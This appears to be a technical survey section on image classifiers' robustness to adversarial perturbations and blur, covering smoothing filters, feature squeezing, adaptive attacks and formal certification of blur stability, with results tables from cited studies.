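Suppose an attacker can change each pixel of a linear classifier's input by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255. The most harmful change darkens every pixel whose brightness raises the margin and brightens every pixel whose brightness lowers it. The table shows how much of the resulting fall in the margin remains after 3×3 filtering in a flat grey area. The last row is for an attack that changes a single pixel by 150 steps. The bilateral filter has equal spatial weights and a range sigma of 25.

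| Perturbation | Averaging | Gaussian, 1-2-1 | Median | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 in a one-pixel checkerboard | 11% | 0% | 100% | 14% |
| ±4 with irregular signs | 11% | 25% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 steps in one direction over a broad area | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel changed by 150 | 11% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that every pixel affects the margin equally strongly. The figures for irregular signs and single pixels are averages over many such patterns.

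The median filter removes a lone altered pixel but works poorly against small changes across the whole image. If the background is 100 and the attack changes every pixel to 96 or 104, the median of any window is also 96 or 104. The filter therefore rearranges the changes without shrinking them, and when their signs are irregular, a pixel keeps its harmful value 64% of the time. The bilateral filter, by contrast, averages away small changes but preserves a pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours.

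No filter in the table weakens a broad change. Smoothing also alters the image itself, so the classifier can still predict the wrong label after a filter removes most of a perturbation.

### Gaussian blur on attacked and nearly blank images

In early tests, mild Gaussian blur undid few attacks. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network to produce a perturbation for each image, changing pixels by at most 16 steps out of 255. They then blurred the attacked images and counted how many the classifier got right. They compared this with results for an older attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the classifier's error.

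| Sigma of the blur | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-made perturbations undone | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Older attack undone | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |

A limit of 16 steps is large, and blur is less effective against larger perturbations. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and measured the share of pixels that received the attacker's chosen label. Blur with a sigma of 1.25 reduced this share from 87.0% to 57.1% for a limit of 5 steps, but only from 98.2% to 78.8% for a limit of 20.

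Blur did far more damage to the images in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a blank white image and tries random changes to single colour values, keeping only those that move the image's embedding closer to a target, such as the CLIP embedding of "a photo of a" followed by a class name. After 50,000 tries, it had changed less than 1% of the values on average. The results look almost empty to a person, but CLIP usually matches them to the target ahead of 999 alternatives.

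Gupta and colleagues then altered 64 finished images in each of three settings. The table shows how often the target still ranked first. Flickr30k is a collection of captioned photographs. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of real photographs from one class.

| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet classes | CLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
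| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 18.8% | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 14.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Cropping to the central 90% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Blur easily disrupts isolated specks on a white background, but cropping, which does no smoothing, did even more damage. These images evidently depend on exact pixel values and positions, so almost any change breaks the match. The images also had no true label to recover, and the search did not allow for later blurring.

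### Feature squeezing

A defender can use the fragility of a perturbation to detect it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image. If the two outputs differ greatly, the system rejects the image as a probable attack. The method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the probability p it gives to each class.
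2. Simplify the image, for example with a median filter, and record the new probabilities q.
3. Add up the absolute differences: score = Σ |p − q|.
4. Reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold. With several filters, use the largest score.

The score runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for complete confidence in two different classes. If the probabilities for three classes change from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A change to 0.7, 0.3 and 0 gives 0.4. Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images scored above it. Choosing a threshold this way requires no examples of attacks.

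"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" uses median filters with windows of 2×2 and 3×3 pixels. A 2×2 window has two middle values, and the filter keeps the larger one. It therefore removes any isolated bright or dark pixel and any pair of adjacent dark pixels, but leaves pairs of adjacent bright pixels. The paper also uses two other methods, which are rounding each colour value to fewer levels and non-local means, a patch-based relative of the bilateral filter.

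The tests used up to eleven attacks per dataset, each on 100 images that the network had labelled correctly. The attacks did not account for the filters. In the table, clean accuracy is measured on ordinary test images, and the last column shows how many successful attacks a detector using only that median filter caught.

| Dataset and filter | Correct labels under attack | Clean accuracy | Attacks detected |
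|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 13.0% | 99.4% | – |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 48.1% | 99.3% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 55.3% | 99.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 2.3% | 94.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 77.3% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet, none | 2.8% | 69.7% | – |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 68.1% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet, 3×3 median | 67.2% | 62.1% | 74.9% |

Even the smallest median window restored most labels on the two colour datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy by four to six points. On ImageNet, widening the window to 3×3 lowered clean accuracy by another three points and restored no more labels overall.

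A detector compares the network's outputs for the original and filtered images instead of replacing the first with the second, so it avoids the loss of accuracy from filtering but raises false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a detector using a 3×3 median filter caught only 48.6% of attacks. To limit false alarms, its threshold had to be 1.94, almost the maximum, because the filter alone made the network switch confidently to another class on about one clean image in twenty.

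The results also varied greatly by attack. The next table shows the share of attacked images that the network labelled correctly after 2×2 median filtering.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One step, same change to every pixel (FGSM) | 38% | 22% |
| Many small steps of the same kind | 56% | 28% |
| Smallest overall distance (Carlini and Wagner) | 83–87% | 81–84% |
| Fewest altered pixels (Carlini and Wagner) | 85–88% | 85% |

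The median filter's success against attacks that change only a few pixels fits the earlier calculation, since the median removes isolated changes. Non-local means restored only 11% of the images attacked this way on CIFAR-10, as expected of a filter that preserves pixels unlike their surroundings.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the simplest of these attacks, yet its effects were the hardest to undo. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because it makes larger changes. On ImageNet, the FGSM images were three to five times as far from the originals as those from the smallest-distance attack. An attack that minimizes the change leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance can move it back. Median filtering also cannot shrink a change that has the same size at every pixel in a flat area.

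Combining the filters improved detection somewhat. The best combinations caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85.9% on ImageNet and 84.5% on CIFAR-10, where the 2×2 median alone caught 83.6%. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported overall detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini and Wagner attacks.

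False alarms may still make such a detector impractical where attacks are rare. On ImageNet, the combined detector rejected 8.3% of clean images. If 100 of 100,000 images were attacks, it would catch about 86 of them and raise about 8,300 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be attacks.

### Attacks that account for the filter

All these detection rates are for attackers who do not know about the filter. An *adaptive attack* uses knowledge of the defence. A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so the attacker can look for perturbations that fool the combination.

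Knowing about the filter makes an attack on the linear classifier more effective. If the pixels' effects on the margin have equal size and irregular signs, an attack that ignores the filter keeps 11% of its effect on average after 3×3 averaging. The best attack on the filter and classifier together keeps 27%, because it pushes whole neighbourhoods in the direction that does the most damage. The filter may also reduce the clean image's margin, in which case even a weakened attack can change the prediction.

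He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested adaptive attacks on feature squeezing. They took 100 random test images from each dataset and kept those the network labelled correctly. They then attacked the network and median filter as a single model, and the attack succeeded on every image at every window size. The table shows the average straight-line distance between the original and attacked images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

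| Median window | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 | 1.29 | – |
| 5×5 | 0.61 | – |

The 3×3 filter, which had restored the most labels on MNIST when the attacker ignored it, gave no protection here. With a 5×5 window, the attack needed less than half the usual change, probably because such a wide median erases parts of the thin strokes in a 28-pixel digit and leaves the network with small margins even before the attack. He and colleagues also evaded the combined detector, which was not much harder to fool than its strongest component, rounding colour values.

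Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper by running the same attack on their own MNIST network with a stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when the attacker had to produce the class that the network considered least likely. Many of the attacked digits were visibly distorted. When the team limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the success rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively.

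This reply shows that the choice of network and threshold matters, but gives little support to median filtering. The MNIST detector also rounded every pixel to pure black or white, which removes most changes below 0.3 on a digit that is already nearly black and white. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test on photographs, where the median filter contributed most to detection. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later found that stronger versions of existing attacks could readily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion.

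The reply also reports results for a detector that randomly varies the brightness cut-off for rounding a pixel to black or white. With no limit on the size of the change, the success rate of attacks seeking any wrong label fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to about 47% when the attack accounted for several possible cut-offs at once, though the distortions were larger.

### Signs of a weak test

A defence can pass a test because the attack missed errors that the network still makes. Most attacks look for these errors by following the network's gradient, and some defences make that gradient missing, misleading or random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

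One of the seven defenses transformed images to remove perturbations, for example by denoising them. Used alone, it left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training held up better, with one network keeping 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and that network's gradients were not obscured.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack's search has failed:

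- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.

These signs help in judging the bilateral filter experiments, where the reported gains are larger than for the median.

### Bilateral filters with chosen and predicted settings

Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, first tested whether any bilateral filter could undo a given attack. They used five attacks on three ImageNet networks, then adjusted the filter by hand for each image. Filtering recovered the label of the unattacked image in 94.2% to 99.2% of cases.

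Very mild filters were often enough. Against multi-step attacks, the windows were 3 to 5 pixels wide and both sigmas were 0.5. A spatial sigma of 0.5 leaves most of the weight on the centre pixel, so these attacks had moved the images barely over the decision boundary. The one-step attack needed a 7-pixel window and a spatial sigma of 3.

The hand-chosen settings show that a suitable filter usually exists, but not that a defender could find it, because Ratzlaff and Li could check each setting against the label they wanted to recover. A defender would not know that label.

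They therefore trained a small convolutional network to choose the settings from the image and a map of its edges. They used 1,000 training images from each attack, with up to ten successful settings per image. The table gives top-label accuracy for the classifier Inception-v3.

| Images | No filter | Predicted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| FGSM | 30.1% | 71.0% |
| Projected gradient descent (many steps) | 0.2% | 71.6% |
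| Many steps with momentum | 0.1% | 63.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 0.7% | 70.1% |
| L-BFGS (smallest change) | 0.0% | 64.2% |

For four of the six attacks, accuracy on filtered attacked images was within two points of accuracy on filtered clean images, so the filter had removed nearly all the harm from the attack. Most of the remaining loss came from filtering itself, which lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. The attacks were again generated without taking the filter into account, and the settings network had been trained on examples of the same kinds of attack.

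To test adaptive attacks, Ratzlaff and Li built a bilateral filter into the classifier as its first layer. The filter is differentiable, so an attack can compute gradients directly through it. The table shows how often the many-step momentum attack succeeded at four limits on the change to each pixel value. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.1 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

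| Limit | Inception-v3 | With filter | Inception-ResNet-v2 | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 21.0% | 89.1% | 59.0% |
| 0.15 | 65.6% | 30.1% | 90.6% | 38.6% |
| 0.3 | 88.2% | 42.2% | 92.2% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 99.6% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 91.8% |

The filter roughly halved the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 at a perturbation limit of 0.3. But there are clear signs that the attack's search was weak. On the filtered Inception-ResNet-v2, its success rate fell from 59.0% to 38.6% when the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.15. Every perturbation allowed at the lower limit is also allowed at the higher one, so a good search would have reached at least 59.0% at 0.15.

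At a limit of 1.0, the attacker could turn every photograph into the same flat grey, and the network would have to give them all the same label. An effective attack would therefore succeed on nearly every image, not 70.8% of them. FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded on 99.8% of images at that limit. So the real protection is smaller than the table suggests, though the experiment does not show by how much.

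The two attacks that look for the smallest change sufficient to fool the classifier also produced larger changes when the filter was used. For DeepFool on Inception-v3, the filter raised the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images from 0.43 to 148, and the altered images had obvious patterns. However, a search that missed smaller sufficient changes would produce the same result.

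Ratzlaff and Li accept that filtering alone cannot stop the strongest attacks, and also combined the filter with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination gave 50.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 45.6% for an earlier adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 87.1% and 87.3%. Under FGSM, the network with the filter was slightly less accurate, at 55.2% against 56.1%.

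### Adding noise before the bilateral filter

Stalder and colleagues add random noise to every image and then apply a bilateral filter ten times, both in training and in use. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 brightness steps out of 255, and an attacker cannot know in advance which noise an image will receive.

They trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, on CIFAR-10 with each part alone and with both together. In the table, the first three attacks may change each value by up to about 8 steps out of 255. The attack in the "averaged" column averages over several draws of the random noise at each step. The last two attacks limit or minimise the overall distance from the original image.

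| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Many steps | Averaged | Limited distance | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Bilateral | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Bilateral, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% | 41.8% |

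The bilateral filter alone gave almost no protection. It raised accuracy under FGSM from 3.5% to 10.0% but did not help against the Carlini and Wagner attack. The same filter raised accuracy on images with strong random noise from 31.9% to 60.3%, so a filter's performance on noisy images is a poor guide to how well it protects against attacks.

Noise helped much more than the filter, and applying the filter after the noise helped further. For four of the five attacks, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains. Under FGSM, for example, the filter added 6.5 points, noise added 19.3, and the two together added 30.4. Using both lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points, only slightly more than using either alone.

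### The geometric argument

Stalder and colleagues explain the combined gain by treating each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The attacker may move the point up to a certain distance, and the classifier mislabels a region within that distance. They hold the region's volume fixed and ask which shape would defeat each defence.

An ideal filter moves every altered image closer to the original. If it halves all perturbations and the attacker's limit is 5, the filtered image ends up at most 2.5 from the original. The attack then works only if the region of misclassified images extends to within 2.5 of the original. Little volume is available there, so the region can extend that far only as a thin filament.

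Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which easily carries it out of a thin filament but not a thick ball. A thick ball at the edge of the attacker's range would defeat noise, but the filter would pull the image out of it. To defeat both defences, the region must be thick and close to the original image, which takes more volume.

But real filters do not shrink every perturbation, so an attacker can switch to patterns that the filter does not weaken. The argument also assumes that filtering does not change clean images. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every practical filter does change them, and they describe their conclusions about the shapes of real adversarial regions as untested.

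When accuracy starts near zero, two defences that work in exactly the same way can also produce the pattern in the table, where the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. Suppose an attack leaves an image with a margin of −10, and each defence raises the margin by 6. Either defence alone leaves the margin at −4, so the image is still misclassified, but both together raise it to 2 and restore the correct label.

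The extra gain also disappeared on ten ImageNet classes, with an attack limit of about 4 steps. Under the many-step attack, accuracy was 10.9% with no defence, 27.0% with the bilateral filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with both. The filter alone did much better here than on CIFAR-10, but its settings were very different. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as on CIFAR-10, the first filter's range sigma of 10 would have made it a plain average. The other filters had a range sigma of 0.5, which also allows averaging across most edges. This result is therefore better evidence about repeated averaging than about edge-preserving smoothing.

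Stalder and colleagues also compared single filters on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, and adding noise preserved accuracy best. At low attack strengths, a bilateral filter applied 20 times came second, and a Gaussian filter did not beat it. The median filter lost accuracy more gradually than the repeated bilateral filter as the attack grew stronger. This ranking may not hold for stronger types of attack, since the bilateral filter's protection nearly vanished when the attack took many steps.

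### Noise and filtering with adversarial training

The combination also improved adversarially trained networks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, again with a limit of about 8 steps. Its last column averages over the random noise. The first three networks are wide residual networks, in increasing order of size or training, and the fourth is much larger.

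| Network | Clean, without / with | AutoAttack, without / with | Averaged version, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 87.4% / 86.3% | 58.3% / 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 89.0% / 88.2% | 61.6% / 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 90.1% / 90.5% | 64.4% / 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 93.0% / 90.1% | 71.4% / 74.3% | 73.0% |

For the smallest network, the gain was nine points under ordinary AutoAttack but only four under the averaged version. The second figure is fairer because the ordinary attack does not fully account for the noise. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one point or less for the three smaller networks and by nearly three for the largest. Stalder and colleagues attribute the larger drop mostly to differences in training, including the use of a third as much artificial data.

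The largest network scored 74.3%, narrowly beating the previous best of 73.7%, which came from a network with no added randomness. Under the averaged version, it scored 73.0%, slightly below the previous best. Its main practical advantage is that it needed less computation, since it was smaller than the earlier network and trained for fewer passes on less data.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for their defence. They tested this and other attacks on two of the smaller networks, and the gain at the usual limit was at least 5.5 points under every attack. At larger limits, the gain was smaller under the custom attack. They think part of the apparent protection against strong perturbations arises because the bilateral filter obscures the gradient.

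Some of the tests were probably too short. In the experiments without adversarial training, FGSM cut the combined defence's accuracy to 33.9%, while the many-step attack cut it only to 36.5%. A weaker result from the many-step attack is one warning sign of a failed search. But a network with adversarial training and no filter showed the same pattern, with 43.7% accuracy under FGSM and 48.1% under the many-step attack, so the filter may not be the cause. The many-step attack took only ten steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. The averaged attack took 50 steps but drew only two noise samples per step.

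The results are reasonable evidence that noise and filtering together raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by a few points, although stronger attacks could reduce the gain. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the filter, because none of the adversarially trained networks was tested with noise alone. On the plain CIFAR-10 network under the averaged attack, noise raised accuracy from 0.2% to 12.0%, and the bilateral filter added another 6.9 points.

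## Proofs that a blur cannot change a prediction

A test can find a blur that changes a classifier's label, but if it finds none, the result covers only the blurs tested. A proof covers every blur in a set, such as all Gaussian blurs with a sigma of up to 4 pixels. Pei and colleagues proved such results for averaging by trying every kernel size. But a Gaussian blur's sigma can take infinitely many values, so a proof over a range of sigmas also needs an argument about the values nobody tried.

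The two main kinds of proof are statistical certificates and deterministic verification. A statistical certificate applies to a modified classifier, which labels many randomly blurred copies of each image and returns the most common label. Its guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. Deterministic verification calculates limits on the original network's scores over the whole set of blurred images. Its guarantee is certain, but the calculation can take too long to finish.

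Both kinds of proof cover one image at a time and show only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore usually report how many images have a label that is both correct and proved stable.

### Voting over randomly blurred copies

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, based a certificate for Gaussian blur on the rule that the variances of successive Gaussian blurs add. The variance is sigma squared, so a variance limit of 36 means a sigma of up to 6 pixels.

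Their classifier blurs each copy of the image by a random variance drawn from an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer. The network labels every copy, and each label counts as one vote. The argument for the guarantee follows, where m is the mean of the random variances and p is the top class's share of the votes on the original image.

1. Suppose someone blurs the image by a variance a before the classifier receives it. A copy with random variance v then has a total variance of a + v.
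2. The classifier is therefore voting on copies of the original image, but with every variance raised by a.
3. No copy now has a variance below a. Above a, every variance is exp(a/m) times as common as before.
4. In the worst case, all the votes for other classes came from copies with variances above a. Their share then grows from 1 − p to exp(a/m) × (1 − p).
5. The top class still wins if that share is below one half, which gives

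a < m × ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

With m = 10, a class that wins 99% of the votes stays the prediction under any blur with a variance up to 39, or a sigma of about 6.3. For a class that wins 90%, the limit is a sigma of 4. The proof does not depend on the network's design, so it works for large networks.

The exact vote share, p, is unknown because the classifier can label only a finite number of copies. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and calculated a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

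The networks were trained on blurred images and tested on 500 images from each dataset. In the table, "attacked" means that an attacker searched for the most harmful blur within the limit.

| Dataset | Largest sigma | Certified accuracy | Voting classifier, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 6 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

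Certified accuracy is at most 2.2 points below accuracy under attack, so the proof fails for few images that are actually safe. The blurs are also severe, because a sigma of 4 pixels on a 32-pixel image corresponds to 28 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on sharp images. The next table shows how that accuracy changes with the mean variance on ImageNet, where an ordinary network scored 74.4%. The second column follows from the formula above.

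| Mean variance, m | Vote share needed for a sigma of 6 | Accuracy on sharp images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

A larger mean lowers the share of votes the top class needs, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. Li and colleagues compared the exponential distribution with two others of equal variance, and the exponential gave the largest average certified blur on all three datasets.

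The same approach can certify a prediction against several changes at once. On ImageNet, it certified correct predictions for 32.8% of images against any combination of Gaussian blur with a sigma of up to 3.2, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%.

The guarantee applies only to the label that wins the vote, so the underlying network may still mislabel individual blurred copies. It also assumes ideal Gaussian blur and does not account for the small errors that arise on a pixel grid.

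### Blurs that do not add

Most other blurs lack the additive property. Blurring with a disc twice, for example, gives a kernel that is strongest in the middle and fades towards the edge, which no single disc can match. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handled such blurs by training a second network to imitate them:

blurred image ≈ H(F₁(blur setting) + F₂(image))

F₁ turns the blur setting into a list of numbers, F₂ turns the image into a list of the same length, and H turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture. This addition inside the network only partly replaces the missing additive rule, because blurring an already blurred image may still differ from applying one stronger blur. Hao and colleagues therefore add a second kind of random noise to the lists to account for this difference.

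With bell-shaped noise, the certified range of blur settings is

R = (Ψ(p) − Ψ(q)) / (2M)

Here p is a lower limit on the average score of the top class, q is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and Ψ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. M has two parts:

M = largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

The noise in the blur setting has standard deviation σ₁, and the added noise has standard deviation σ₂. D measures how far the blur departs from the additive rule. If D is zero, R reduces to the usual formula for an additive blur. A larger D shrinks the certified range.

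The network also imitates the blur imperfectly. Hao and colleagues proved that the range for the real blur is at least R × (1 − Aε), where ε is a limit on the imitation error and A depends on the imitating network. The results in the table include this correction. Each blur has its own strength scale, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Blur | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
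|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 91.0% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| Rotational | 95.9% | 39.7% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Zoom | 93.9% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Defocus | 89.2% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 16.6% |

The figure for defocus on CIFAR-10 is low because the classifier itself is vulnerable, not because the proof is weak. An attacker could reduce its accuracy to 25.5%, so no method could have certified much more than 25%.

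### Verifying a network as it is

A deterministic verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. If the margin's whole range is positive, no input in the set can change the label. If the range includes negative values, some input in the set may change the label, or the calculated range may be too wide.

In *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to cover every smoothing kernel of a given size. A weighted mean lies between the darkest and brightest pixels in the window, so they used those two values as each pixel's limits. The verifier then let every pixel vary independently between its limits.

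This set is far larger than the set of pictures a blur can produce. In a checkerboard of 0 and 255, every 3×3 window contains both values, so every pixel may take any value and the set includes every possible picture. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) repeated the method on four groups of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and, with a 3×3 window, verified none of 197 cases. In 196 of them, the verifier found misclassified pictures in the set, but a single blur kernel may be unable to produce them.

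A smaller set needs a formula that links the pixels. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, had such a formula for haze, which mixes each pixel with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × pixel + ε × fog colour

A hazed image changes linearly with the haze density ε, which suits a verifier. The weights of a Gaussian kernel change nonlinearly with sigma, so Paterson and colleagues tested blur empirically instead of verifying it formally. They used binary search to look for the blur strength at which the label changed. This search can miss a label change that reverses under stronger blur. For haze, the search and the formal proof agreed on all 30 images they checked, but they did not make this comparison for blur.

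### One variable for the strength of a blur

Brückner and Lomuscio gave blur the same straight-line form as haze by mixing the image with its own blurred copy. They start from the identity kernel, which has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere and leaves the image unchanged. A variable z, running from 0 to 1, turns it gradually into the target kernel:

kernel(z) = (1 − z) × identity + z × target

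For the 3×3 averaging kernel, every target weight is 1/9, so at strength z the centre weight is (1 − z) + z/9 = 1 − 8z/9 and each of the other eight weights is z/9. At z = 0.5, the centre weight is 5/9 and each neighbour's weight is 1/18. The nine weights sum to 1 at every strength.

Filtering with this kernel gives

filtered image = image + z × (fully blurred image − image)

For a given photograph, the image and the difference in brackets are both fixed lists of numbers. A pixel with value 190 surrounded by pixels with value 100 becomes 190 − 80z, and each of those neighbours becomes 100 + 10z. The calculation is one linear layer with z as its only input, so Brückner and Lomuscio place it in front of the unchanged network and run an ordinary verifier on the combination. The verifier then has one input variable instead of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

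An earlier invented example shows how the verifier works. The margin was 50 − max(0, 100 − D), where D was the left column minus the right. Averaging the rows lowered D from 160 to 0, so at blur strength z, D is 160 × (1 − z).

1. For z from 0 to 1, D lies between 0 and 160 and the margin between −50 and 50. This range does not settle the question, so the verifier splits it in half.
2. For z from 0 to 0.5, D lies between 80 and 160 and the margin between 30 and 50. The label is proved stable here.
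3. For z from 0.5 to 1, the margin lies between −50 and 30. Trying z = 1 gives −50, which is a counterexample.

In a large network, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, but splitting narrows them. Splitting takes little computation with one variable but quickly becomes impractical with thousands.

### What the verifier proved

Brückner and Lomuscio verified ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it had labelled correctly. The table shows how many labels they proved would not change under averaging at any strength up to the given limit. The last column is for a sharpening kernel.

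| Kernel size | z up to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Sharpening, z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 32 | 46 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 24 | 22 | 43 |
| 7 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 22 | 14 | 40 |
| 9 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 | 40 |

In every case, the verifier either verified the image or found a counterexample within its 30-minute limit. The 18 failures at size 3 and full strength are therefore real label changes. Four images failed even at a strength of 0.2, where a 3×3 kernel still gives the centre pixel 82% of the weight.

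For the three larger kernels, size mattered little up to a strength of 0.6, probably because the mixture still contained at least 40% of the sharp image. At full strength, it contained none of the sharp image, and the number of stable labels fell from 22 at size 5 to 10 at size 9. Sharpening at size 9 left 40 labels stable, which fits Brückner and Lomuscio's explanation that blur removes information while sharpening emphasises edges and texture.

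A proof for a 9×9 average does not cover sizes 3, 5 or 7, though the word "strength" may suggest that it does, so each kernel needs its own run. At z = 0.5, the 9×9 average looks like a sharp picture with a blurred one laid over it, and no smaller averaging kernel gives the same result.

Brückner and Lomuscio also verified straight motion blur in four directions. With a 9-pixel kernel at full strength, three simple MNIST networks kept the following numbers of stable labels out of 45:

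| Direction of blur | Stable labels |
|---|---|
| 0° | 26 |
| 45° | 16 |
| 90° | 36 |
| 135° | 13 |

Length partly explains the diagonal results, since nine pixels on a diagonal span about 1.4 times the distance of nine in a row. This difference in length cannot explain the gap between 0° and 90°. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, direction made little difference, with 17 to 21 of the 50 labels stable.

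### Free kernel entries and pixel noise

A network may keep its prediction for every image on the line between a sharp image and one blurred copy, yet change it for an image just off that line. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, by Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, presents VeriDou, a method that searches a wider set of perturbations. It gives each kernel entry its own variable, with set limits, and can also add independent noise to the pixels. For a fixed image, the perturbation is still a linear layer, but with many more inputs.

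The table shows results for horizontal motion blur on 300 cases, using one of three verifiers with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The noise changes each value by up to 0.04, or about 10 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Allowed changes | Proved stable | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
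| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Duong and colleagues also compared five groups of networks, counting only counterexamples whose visible-difference score stayed below a set limit. Noise alone produced counterexamples in 0 to 20% of cases. Noise combined with freely varying kernel entries produced them in 65 to 99% of cases for four of the groups, and in 24% for the fifth, Oval21. Duong and colleagues attribute Oval21's lower rate to robust training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network with the 65% rate had also undergone adversarial training, according to Brückner and Lomuscio.

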